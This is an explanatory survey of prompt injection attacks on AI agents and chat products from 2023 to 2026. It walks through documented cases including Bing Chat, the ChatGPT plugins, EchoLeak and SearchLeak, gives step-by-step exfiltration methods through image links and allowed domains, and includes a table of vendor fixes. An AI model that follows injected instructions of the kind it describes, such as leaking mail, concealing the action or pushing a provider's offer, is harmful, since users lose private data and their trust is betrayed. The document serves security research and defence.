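# Prompt injection in successive AI agents and browsers, 2023 to 2026

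## What prompt injection is and why AI agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, and the software does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, an email or a shared file instead of sending it to the model directly. The text takes effect when the model reads it during someone else's task.

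The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only writes text can be made to write the wrong text. In an AI agent, a language model chooses an action, carries it out with tools such as a mail client or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing the next one. If an agent takes a stranger's text as an instruction, it can send messages, delete files or buy things in its user's name. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison listed data-stealing attacks of this kind against more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025.

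The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which OpenAI's model GPT-3 was asked to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction inside it and returned a phrase he had chosen. The next day, Willison described this as a security exploit in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and proposed calling it prompt injection. He later credited an earlier use of the term to the Twitter user @himbodhisattva, who had asked on 13 May 2022 whether services built on GPT-3 were open to such an attack. OpenAI may have learned of the flaw even earlier. Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, but it released this account only after Willison's post.

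### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Anything meant to influence the answer has to be in that sequence. For example, a mail assistant's software starts with the developer's instructions, which describe the assistant's job and tools. It then adds the user's request, followed by the emails the assistant fetches, and passes everything to the model as one sequence.

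Developers using GPT-3 pasted the user's text onto the end of their own prompt. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw that arises when programmers carelessly paste user text into database queries. He wanted an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered a model with roughly that design, but it still followed instructions placed in the data input. In April 2023, Willison added a note to his post saying that a real separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

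In newer models, special tokens mark where the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's own output and tool results each begin and end. Developers train the model to give their instructions priority over the user's and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. An operating system refuses a program that asks for a file it has no right to open, however the request is phrased. A language model has no component that enforces its priorities in this way. The tokens of an email enter into the computation of the next token just as those of the user's request do, and training only makes it less likely that the model will follow an instruction in the email. *Prompt injection* (Willison, April 2023) gives an early example in which text in the user's message made GPT-4 abandon the task set by its separate developer instructions.

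In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role labels affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, their "role probe", to identify the label from the activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the labels' effect. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when they removed the labels and 85% when they labeled the entire conversation as user text.

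The more important test for agents uses text written like a user's message but labeled as tool output. For three models, the probe gave such text a 79% to 88% probability of being the user's. If a model relied on the label, that probability would be close to zero.

Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get agents to leak data and sorted them by how strongly the probe misidentified the source of the text. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. This correlation could have other explanations, but another of their experiments suggests that style is a cause. When they reworded attack texts to keep the argument but remove the imitation of a trusted source, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

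Training does give models some protection. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained an injected instruction (the attacker's text inside the content). Plain injected instructions succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. Versions that imitated a more trusted source succeeded in 56–70% of attempts on every model. Ye and colleagues offer an explanation that seems natural given the data. A model may resist because it detects where the text came from, which would also protect it against new attacks, or because the text resembles attacks from its training, which would not. They think current defences mostly rely on that resemblance. The models they tested date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to newer ones.

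### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the injected text is the user's own message. Goodside's translations were direct injections. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers used direct injection to steer the bot through their tweets, and one of them got it to threaten the president, which embarrassed the startup.

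In indirect injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the user is the victim. Kai Greshake and colleagues coined the term for their 2023 work, which included an attack on Bing Chat through a web page. Indirect injection can also happen by accident. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Willison (2025) describes a demonstration chatbot that used the documentation for one of his software tools to answer questions. Asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a gerbil that liked snacks. Its search for the passage closest to the question had returned release notes that included a sample prompt for making a model play a gerbil.

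Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to get past a model's own rules, for instance to obtain a drug recipe that its developer trained it to withhold. Willison distinguishes the two because prompt injection needs an application that puts trusted and untrusted text into one sequence, while jailbreaking needs only a model with safety rules. Others use the terms differently. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a blog post by the security vendor Pillar Security, points out that two widely used catalogues of flaws and attacks, from OWASP and MITRE, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a source with more authority than the user.

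There is a practical argument for the narrower usage. A request for a drug recipe is objectionable in itself, and a filter can learn to spot it. But a user might tell a mail assistant on any working day to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address, so that instruction is a problem only when someone else wrote it. Willison therefore warns developers against buying a "prompt injection" filter that its maker trained on jailbreaks. He has also seen developers equate the two and then dismiss both, because they consider an embarrassing answer from a chatbot the model vendor's problem.

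Prompt injection and jailbreaking partly overlap. Many chat products put some of their safety rules in the developer's instructions, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can help an attacker get past defences against injection.

### An agent summarises the unread mail

Suppose a user asks a mail agent to summarise the day's unread messages. The model's input so far consists of the developer's instructions and this request. The model generates a line of text that calls for the unread mail, using a format the developer specified. The model has no connection to the mail server, so an ordinary program around it recognises the call in its output, logs in with the user's credentials and collects the messages.

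The program then appends the emails to the sequence, with sender, subject and body. Willison explained the danger using a phone assistant that Justin Alvey built in 2023. The sample dialogue in its prompt put mail search results under the same heading as the user's own words. Current models have a separate label for tool results, but it has the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured.

The model then continues the sequence, which now includes several paragraphs by people the user may never have met. Normally it writes a summary. But suppose one of the messages contains an injected instruction to find password-reset emails, forward them to an outside address and delete the traces. If the model follows it, the next output is another tool call, which searches the mailbox. The program runs the search and appends the results, and the model continues with a call to send mail. The program has no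 way to distinguish a call prompted by the user's request from one prompted by a stranger's email, so it sends the message. To the mail provider, this looks like a logged-in customer forwarding some mail. Finally, the model writes the summary the user wanted, so the user has no reason to look further.

All the attacker needed was the user's email address. The attack required no stolen password and no malicious program on the user's machine.

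The same prompt injection may fail once and succeed later, because language models do not give the same output on every run. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts under stated conditions. An agent that has ignored ten hostile emails may still follow the instructions in the eleventh, so a user's past experience with an agent is a poor guide to its safety.

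Computer security has an older term for a program in this position, the confused deputy. Someone who lacks the program's legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority for them. The usual example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on a shared computer. The compiler is allowed to write to the billing file because it records charges there. A customer who isn't allowed to change the billing file names it as the destination for the compiler's output. The operating system checks the compiler's permission and allows the write, so the compiler overwrites the file.

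The mail agent fits this description closely. The sender of the hostile email has no rights over the mailbox, but the agent has all of its user's rights, and the mail server checks only the agent's credentials. The compiler is easier to fix because its programmers know how the file name reaches it, so they can have it check the customer's own permission before writing to that file. In the mail agent, the model computes the call to forward a message from its entire input sequence. In the ordinary design, nothing records which part of that sequence led to the call, so the program around the model cannot tell whose permission to check.

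### Three conditions for data theft

Some agents are much more exposed than others, and Willison proposed a simple way to identify them. An injected instruction can steal data if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. A mail agent has all three properties from the start, because it can read a private mailbox, receives text from anyone and can send messages. Other agents acquire them one at a time, as users connect tools that look harmless on their own.

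The theft in the mail example fails if any one of the three is missing. If the developer removes the agent's ability to send email, the injected instruction may still set off a search for password-reset emails, but the results stay in the conversation between the agent and its user. This works only if the developer also blocks the other routes for data. A web request can carry data in its address, and so can an image that the program loads from an outside server or a link that the user clicks. Willison adds a route that involves no tool, in which the agent shows the user a false error message and asks the user to paste a block of coded text into a website.

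Even with all those routes closed, an agent that can delete mail can still delete the wrong mail. It can also file a bank's warning where nobody will look or leave an important message out of a summary. Similarly, an agent with a new, empty mailbox has no private data worth stealing, but a hostile message could still get it to send fraudulent mail from its user's address. Of the three changes, only removing untrusted content would prevent indirect injection altogether, but an agent that reads no mail from outsiders cannot do what this user asked.

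Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that his conditions cover only data theft. He preferred a rule that Meta had published days earlier, in which the third condition also covers any ability to change things, such as deleting a file or placing an order. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent to meet at most two of the three conditions. Willison soon found a gap in that rule too, because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Meta replied that its second condition covers all sensitive systems as well as private data, and it changed the label on the permitted pairs of conditions from "safe" to "lower risk".

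Prompt injection can also do harm by steering an agent's recommendations, without leaking or deleting anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied agents that recommend products and services based on what they know about their users. The attacker was a provider that controlled only the text about its own offer. It could not see the user's data and gained no permissions. Its injected instructions were generic and fixed in advance, and they left the agent to work out which of the user's needs the offer might meet. GPT-5 was the agent, and six other models or copies of it played the user. Users chose the provider's offer more often in all 18 combinations of setting and simulated user. The average increases over neutral text were 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in the three settings.

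The experiment is weak evidence of how often a person would accept the offer, because the users were language models, the tasks were synthetic, and the offer always met the user's basic requirements. It does show a kind of harm that a ban on outgoing data would not prevent. The agent never sent out the user's private information, but used it to argue for the provider's offer.

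## The first demonstrations against Bing Chat and ChatGPT plugins

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot that combined an OpenAI model with its search engine, to its first users on 7 February 2023. Later that month, Greshake and colleagues released their paper on indirect prompt injection. Researchers studying hostile prompts had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

The researchers had no access to Bing Chat when they wrote the first version of the paper, so they attacked applications they had built themselves. They got access soon afterwards, and a longer version adds tests on Bing Chat itself.

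### Four delivery routes and six kinds of harm

Greshake and colleagues sorted the attacks by how the injected instruction reaches the model. In passive delivery, the attacker leaves it where the system is likely to look, such as a web page that ranks high in search results. In active delivery, the attacker sends it, for example in an email to someone whose assistant reads the mail. In user-driven delivery, the victim copies a passage from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot without noticing the added instruction. Hidden delivery is a way to disguise the other three. The attacker can put the instruction in an image, or plant a short one that makes the model fetch a longer one.

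The researchers tested the two-step version of the attack on an application that answered questions using a search tool. For a question about Albert Einstein, the tool returned a mock Wikipedia article with a comment in its source code, which a browser does not display. The comment led the model to run a second search, which returned the attacker's full instructions. The model followed them and answered in a pirate accent, while still giving Einstein's correct date of birth.

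The paper groups the harms under six headings: information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and availability. Intrusion covers attacks that keep control of a system over time, and malware includes injected instructions that spread themselves. Availability attacks stop a system from working, for instance by giving a chatbot so much background work that it times out. Security engineers had long used similar categories for ordinary software, but here the attacker needed only to write some text and get the model to read it.

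The purpose-built applications were chat assistants made from a common open-source library and an OpenAI model, at first text-davinci-003 and later GPT-4. Depending on the test, the assistant could search, load web pages, read and send mail, or keep notes. In one test, an injected instruction made the assistant fetch new commands from the attacker's server before it answered, so the attacker could keep changing its behaviour remotely. The researchers also attacked GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Text they placed in a comment in one file changed what Copilot suggested in another.

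The paper gives no attack success rates. It shows that each attack worked, sometimes in a single transcript, and Greshake and colleagues left systematic measurement to future work because the result depends on what the user asks and how the conversation develops. They did report that their injected instructions often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill this took. In the two-step test, the injected instruction made up only 1.8% of the text in the model's input. The Copilot attack was much more fragile and lost most of its effect inside larger programs. The paper is good evidence that such attacks were possible and easy to write, but it provides very little evidence of how often they would have succeeded against users.

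### An open tab in Bing Chat

The Bing Chat demonstration was public by 1 March 2023, when Willison (2023) linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*. It used an optional feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing Chat, running in a sidebar, read the open page.

The attack began with a web page containing invisible text. When a user opened the page and started a conversation in the sidebar, the software added content from the open tab, including the invisible text, to the model's input. The user did not have to mention the page.

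The chatbot then claimed that the regular Bing Chat was offline and introduced itself, in a pirate accent, as the replacement. The injected instruction also secretly directed the chatbot to find out the user's real name and get it to the attacker. In another example, which Vice described in *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, the chatbot said it was placing an order for the user and needed a credit card number.

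Bing Chat could read web pages and talk to the user, but it could not open a mailbox or spend money, so the attack worked only if the user typed in the private details. A wary user could refuse, but the request appeared in a Microsoft product the user had chosen to open, not in the kind of strange website or unexpected email that people have learned to distrust.

Greshake told Vice that the injected instruction stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. He also said that an attacker could put the text in a comment on someone else's website instead of setting up their own. He and his colleagues tested only on local files, to keep other users' chatbots from picking up the text, so they never showed a hostile page reaching Bing Chat through an ordinary search.

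In some other tests, Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat misinform the user without asking the user for anything. One injected instruction was meant to keep The New York Times out of its answers. Bing Chat ran searches that supported this aim, and in one session it cited an article about the newspaper losing its Twitter verification mark as evidence that it had lost its credibility. Greshake and colleagues thought this behavior would become more dangerous in more autonomous systems, because the model was gathering material that reinforced the attacker's instruction.

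Greshake and colleagues reported the flaw privately to Microsoft and OpenAI. They noted on the demonstration's web page that Microsoft was blocking Bing Chat from reading content on GitHub Pages, which hosted the demonstration. The block stopped the published demonstration but would not stop the same text on another host. Microsoft told Vice that it was taking appropriate action and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. Greshake and colleagues concluded from later tests that Microsoft seemed to filter what users typed and what the model wrote, but not the pages the model read.

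The researchers called it a grey area whether they had found an entirely new vulnerability, because developers already knew that a prompt could steer a language model. OpenAI had just published its format for the role labels in a model's input. According to Vice, the company said this gave it an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". Role labels had still not solved the problem when Ye and colleagues tested them three years later.

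### A video transcript takes over a plugin session

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Plugins connected the chatbot to outside services, so it could search for flights through Expedia or work with a user's mail through Zapier, which links online accounts. In its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI acknowledged that its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email, and it started with a small group of users for this reason. A wider release of plugins and web browsing began on 12 May, according to Losey (2023) in *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4*.

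The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon began publishing attacks on his blog, Embrace the Red. For the first, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, he added an instruction to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos. Viewers rarely look at a transcript, but the plugin VoxScript fetched it whenever a user asked ChatGPT for a summary. After reading it, ChatGPT printed a phrase Rehberger had chosen, took on the character of a genie and told jokes. Willison wrote in a link post with the same title on 15 May 2023 that this was the first such attack on a ChatGPT plugin he had seen in the wild.

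In Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, the site's editor repeated the experiment and got ChatGPT to follow the injected text about 20% of the time. ChatGPT would add a joke or some song lyrics to a summary, but it ignored most of the other instructions he tried. He had no success with another video plugin or with two plugins that read PDFs, and wondered whether they were more secure. A week later, Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that injected instructions could work in PDFs too.

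### From a web page to the user's mail

A joke at the end of a summary does no damage, so Rehberger next looked for a case in which text from one plugin would trigger another. He found one by accident when he had ChatGPT open a web page and text on the page made it search for flights with the Expedia plugin. The search was harmless, but the user had not asked for it.

On 19 May, Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, drew attention to a more serious version. Rehberger used WebPilot, a plugin that loads web pages, together with Zapier's plugin, to which the user had granted access to a Gmail account. He set out the sequence in the Embrace the Red post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*:

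1. The user asks ChatGPT to visit a page, and WebPilot returns its text with an injected instruction inside.
2. ChatGPT calls the Zapier plugin and retrieves the user's latest email.
3. ChatGPT summarises the email and adds the summary to the end of a web address on a server that Rehberger controls.
4. ChatGPT has WebPilot load that address, and the summary arrives at the server as part of the request.

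Rehberger believed this was the first complete attack of its kind to access private data and send it out (data exfiltration). The user only had to ask about a web page. In Bing Chat, the attacker had to persuade the user to reveal their name, whereas here the plugin already had permission to read the user's email.

OpenAI had limited its own browsing plugin to loading pages, so the plugin could not submit forms. The company acknowledged that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. Rehberger used a different browsing plugin, but his attack only required loading a page.

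He called the attack "cross plugin request forgery", after cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as the settings page of a home router. The other site accepts the request because it comes from the user's own browser. In the plugin version, text that one plugin fetches makes ChatGPT, the confused deputy, call a second plugin, which accepts the call because it carries the user's authorisation.

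Rehberger observed in the Embrace the Red post *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* that the plugin version is worse in one respect, because the attacker can obtain the reply to a forged request. On the web, the attacker's page normally cannot read the reply, so a forged request is mainly useful for changing something. ChatGPT puts the second plugin's reply into the same conversation as the injected instruction, so the model can pass it on to the attacker. Even a plugin that can only look things up may therefore leak what it finds.

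### Confirmation, one plugin at a time

Zapier responded quickly with what Rehberger called an authenticated confirmation. Before the plugin acted, the user had to approve the request on Zapier's own website, where the model could not act on their behalf. An approval link in the chat would not have been enough, because an injected instruction could have made ChatGPT open it.

This protected Zapier's users but did not change any other plugin. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a question on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked what OpenAI planned to do about the attack and what plugin developers could do in the meantime. He worried that having to approve every request on another website made a plugin unpleasant to use. The replies offered no general fix.

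OpenAI changed its guidance to plugin makers and said it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user to confirm. In *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, a forum member replying to Dariel listed the review rules and gave Zapier as the example to follow. Rehberger doubted that OpenAI was enforcing the confirmation rule. In the Embrace the Red post *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he reported that 51 of the 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act on an account at another. He tested a few of the 51 and found more that were vulnerable to his attack.

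One plugin, Chat with Code, gave ChatGPT access to a user's account on GitHub, where programmers store their projects. Rehberger built a web page whose text led ChatGPT to use the plugin to make the user's private projects public. He had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times and received little response.

OpenAI removed Chat with Code after an incident that apparently involved no attacker. A Reddit user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's task list. The case reached the front page of the discussion site Hacker News, and hours later OpenAI took the plugin down because it did not ask for confirmation. Rehberger welcomed the removal but noted that other plugins were still vulnerable. He wanted OpenAI to solve the problem in ChatGPT itself, so that users would not have to rely on every plugin developer being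 careful.

When OpenAI released a general tool-calling feature for developers in June 2023, it warned that data from a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions (quoted in *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*). It later retired the original plugins. *Security & Privacy*, its current guidance for developers of the plugins' successors, tells them to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to require human confirmation for irreversible operations. The confirmation requirement is close to the rule that followed Zapier's fix, but because it applies only to irreversible operations, it would not cover reading a mailbox.

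### What Greshake and colleagues expected next

Much of the 2023 paper was about products that did not exist yet or that the researchers could not test. In their early tests, the model often lost track of the attacker's goal partway through. They expected larger models to make the attacks easier, since a model that follows instructions better would also follow an attacker's instructions better. Four narrower forecasts can be checked against later products.

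The first forecast was of a worm, malicious software that copies itself from one victim to the next. A mail assistant built for the test read a message and followed its injected instruction to send the same text to everyone in the address book. The published transcript ends when the message goes out, before a second assistant has read it. To fulfil the forecast, the text would have to pass through the assistants of at least two users in a real product, with no person forwarding it.

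Greshake and colleagues also expected products to gain long-term memory, and attackers to use it. They gave an assistant a place to store notes, and an injected instruction made it save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until a question prompted it to read its notes, which resumed the attack. In a released product, an injected instruction could likewise take effect in a later conversation, after the original web page or email is gone.

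The researchers had weaker evidence for attacks through images. They had no access to the version of GPT-4 that could read pictures, and reported only some success with smaller models such as LLaVA. They still expected similar attacks to work through any new type of input. It would clearly confirm this if a released product followed an instruction contained only in an image.

Greshake and colleagues named Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office mail and documents, as a product they would have liked to test. They foresaw an email that takes control of the assistant reading it. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT came close to this within months, but his injected instruction was on a web page that the user had chosen to visit.

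## One data leak fixed separately in each product

On 9 April 2023, some weeks before he published his attack through the Zapier plugin, Rehberger reported a simpler data leak to OpenAI. It required only ChatGPT's ability to display an image, whereas the Zapier attack required a tool that could open web pages.

Chat applications let the model format its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images. To include an image, the model writes a web address, and the application fetches the image from there. An injected instruction makes the model put private data in that address, as in the Zapier attack. The address points to the attacker's server and ends with a summary of the conversation, which the application sends when it requests the image. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the attack works even if the server returns no image.

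Roman Samoilenko had found the same flaw at the end of March. In his version, which Willison described on 14 April, a website added an instruction to the text a user copied from it, and the user then pasted both into ChatGPT. Plugins soon made the pasting unnecessary. OpenAI still told Rehberger that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

A web address can hold only a limited amount of text. In September 2023, in the Embrace the Red post *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger got past that limit with plugins that turn text into documents, QR codes or videos. The injected instruction made ChatGPT put the conversation into such a file, which the plugin stored online, and then leak only the file's address. One conversation was turned into a video with subtitles. Rehberger sent OpenAI a draft of the post and got an automated reply.

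### How an application can close the exit

In this leak, the model follows an injected instruction and the application then loads an image. Developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore the instruction, but the application is ordinary software, so they can program it to detect image links and not load them. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instruction or whether the model obeyed it.

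The simplest rule is to load no outside image automatically. Anthropic adopted it for Claude within two weeks of a report in July 2023. Users then had to click before an image appeared, according to the Embrace the Red post *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Amazon went further with Amazon Q, its assistant for businesses. Rehberger had shown that an injected instruction could produce a false sign-in link that would leak the data in its address if the user clicked it. According to his Embrace the Red post *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*, Amazon replaced web addresses in answers with a notice that they were not being displayed. This protects people who would have clicked but also removes useful links.

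Developers who want to keep some images can have their website send the browser a content security policy that lists the domains from which images may load. The browser blocks images from all other domains. Microsoft introduced such a policy for Bing Chat after Rehberger reported the image leak there on 8 April 2023. The Embrace the Red post *Bing Chat* lists four permitted addresses, all belonging to Bing, which the chatbot needed to show the pictures it generated.

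OpenAI did not act until December 2023, when it made ChatGPT's web version check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before loading the image. In the Embrace the Red post *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger called this a step in the right direction, but he tried 36 image addresses on his own server, one for each letter and digit, and nine still loaded. That was enough to leak small amounts of data slowly, because the server's owner can infer information from which addresses the application requests. The iPhone app had no check. Tenable's *TRA-2025-06* (2025) reported that the check approved bing.com addresses that redirect to other websites, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published.

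Anthropic had a similar problem with a tool that opens web pages for Claude. The tool blocked addresses that Claude had composed, so an injected instruction could not make Claude add private data to an address. But the tool did follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul built a website on which Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opened.

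### Allowed domains that store data

A list of allowed domains limits which servers the browser contacts, but a stranger may still be able to read data sent to an allowed server. Google Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, had this weakness in September 2023, when Google connected it to users' mail and documents. Its policy blocked Rehberger's server but allowed every address under google.com. Google Apps Script lets anyone run a small program at a google.com address, so he wrote one that copied incoming data into a document he owned. In the Embrace the Red post *Hacking Google Bard*, he says Google confirmed a fix on 19 October, a month after his report. The list of allowed domains had not changed and images still loaded, so he inferred that Google now filtered data out of image addresses.

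That December, Willison described the same weakness in Writer, a writing assistant for companies. Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor had found that Writer's policy allowed all of cloudfront.net, a hosting domain that many unrelated customers share. Writer first replied that this was not a security issue, but the leak appeared to be closed by 18 December.

More than two years after the Bard attack, PromptArmor found much the same problem in the mail application Superhuman. A user asked its assistant to summarise recent mail, which included an email containing an injected instruction. The assistant put material from dozens of other emails, some financial, legal or medical, into the address of an image link. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, that address belonged to a Google Form the attacker had created, and Superhuman's policy allowed docs.google.com.

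Google Forms accepts answers in the web address. When the browser requested the "image", it submitted the form, and Google saved the emails where the form's owner could read them. The policy had worked as designed, since the browser contacted only an approved domain. Willison (2026) credited Superhuman with treating the report as a high-priority incident and fixing it.

PromptArmor then used an image link to a Google Form to attack OpenAI's agent Codex while it was sorting a user's email. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

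### Allowed domains that pass data on

In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft an attack called EchoLeak on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that Greshake and colleagues had wanted to test. Rehberger had shown in 2024 that an email could make Copilot search a user's mail for login codes, but he wrote in the Embrace the Red post *Microsoft Copilot* that the image route from Bing Chat no longer worked. Aim Labs got that route working again, and the attack's final step used one of the services on an allowed domain that fetch any address they receive.

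*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot may retrieve that email along with internal files. Aim Labs made this more likely by filling the email with passages on common office subjects. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and Copilot then wrote an image link containing sensitive text from its input. A filter meant to remove outside links from the answer missed one of the ways to write them.

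The browser would still have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but the policy allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses. The browser requested the image through that service, which passed the request, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The email had also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw at most a broken image.

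Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers.

Willison (2025) considered EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. That is closer to the truth than Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first known data theft by prompt injection in a production system, or Aim Labs' description of it as a new threat unique to AI applications. Bing Chat and Bard were public products, and Rehberger's image leaks in them also needed no click. EchoLeak is more notable for starting with an unsolicited email and getting past so many separate defences in a row.

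Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked data through another relay a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins when a user clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which passes the attacker's text to Copilot as a search query. Copilot searches the user's mail and writes an image link into its answer. Microsoft's safeguard acted on the finished answer, but the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing, an allowed domain, whose image search fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it in June 2026, according to TechRadar. Microsoft's 2023 repair of Bing Chat had allowed four addresses, including www.bing.com, the host that relayed the data here.

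A list of allowed domains can also become unsafe without being edited. In September 2025, Willison reported on a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents. The injected instruction came in through a public form for sales enquiries, and the policy still included a domain that Salesforce had let expire. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data on their server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on the links its agents produce.

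The maintainer of such a list has to know who owns each domain, whether outsiders can store data there, and whether any service on it fetches or redirects to other addresses. The answers can change whenever the domain's owner adds a feature. Varonis recommends reviewing lists for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. Listing exact hosts instead of everything under google.com leaves less to review, but even an exact host such as www.bing.com could still relay data.

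### Whether a fix reaches the next product

These repairs are in the program that displays the model's output, so they don't protect other applications, even those that use the same model, and companies have often had to repeat them. Five weeks after Microsoft announced its Bing Chat fix, Rehberger reported an image leak in its Azure AI Playground, according to his Embrace the Red post *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, was already tracking the flaw internally when he reported it in Copilot Chat, according to the Embrace the Red post *GitHub Copilot Chat*. Anthropic fixed the leak on Claude's website in July 2023 and a similar one in its iPhone app in December 2024.

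Google's products repeated the flaw most often. Within weeks of confirming the Bard fix, Google received a report of the same flaw in NotebookLM, a tool for questioning uploaded documents. AI Studio had it in August 2024. In November 2025, a researcher reported a data leak through images in Antigravity, Google's new programming application, and said that Google had classed it as intended behaviour. PromptArmor separately extracted credentials through Antigravity's browser tool, whose default list of allowed domains included a site that records incoming requests. Google listed data exfiltration among Antigravity's known issues and said it was working on fixes.

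The table gives the main cases in order of report. A dash means that these dates do not give an interval.

| Product | Reported | First response | Fix | Time to fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | Acknowledged | Images from a few domains only | 68 days | Embrace the Red |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | "Won't fix" | Address check on the web version, partial | Over 8 months | Embrace the Red |
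| Claude | 12 July 2023 | Confirmed in 6 days | Images load after a click | 14 days | Embrace the Red |
| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | – | Apparently a filter on image addresses | 30 days at most | Embrace the Red |
| Writer | 29 November 2023 | Not a security issue | Leak apparently closed | About 19 days | Willison |
| Amazon Q | 4 December 2023 | Working on a fix within a week | Notice in place of web addresses | 25 days | Embrace the Red |
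| Google NotebookLM | December 2023 | – | Deployed 18 April 2024 | About 4 months | Willison |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Valid, already tracked | Images apparently no longer displayed | 108 days at most | Embrace the Red |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | Partial repairs by April | Server-side fix in May | About 4 months | Reddy and Gujral |
| Google Antigravity (image leak) | November 2025 | Intended behaviour | None by 25 November 2025 | – | Willison |
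| Superhuman | By January 2026 | High-priority incident | Fixed by 12 January 2026 | – | Willison |
| OpenAI Codex | 21 April 2026 | Request for details on 6 May | Fixed | – | PromptArmor |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | By June 2026 | Rated critical | Patched in June 2026 | – | Varonis |

There is some evidence that companies learn from one another. Rehberger noticed that Amazon's notice resembled one in Microsoft 365 Chat, although two teams could easily arrive at such a simple fix independently. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as stating that Gemini does not display outside images and that EchoLeak's image route therefore does not apply to it. So Google's engineers knew of a flaw in a competitor's product and had a defence against it in Gemini, but Google's Antigravity still had an image leak.

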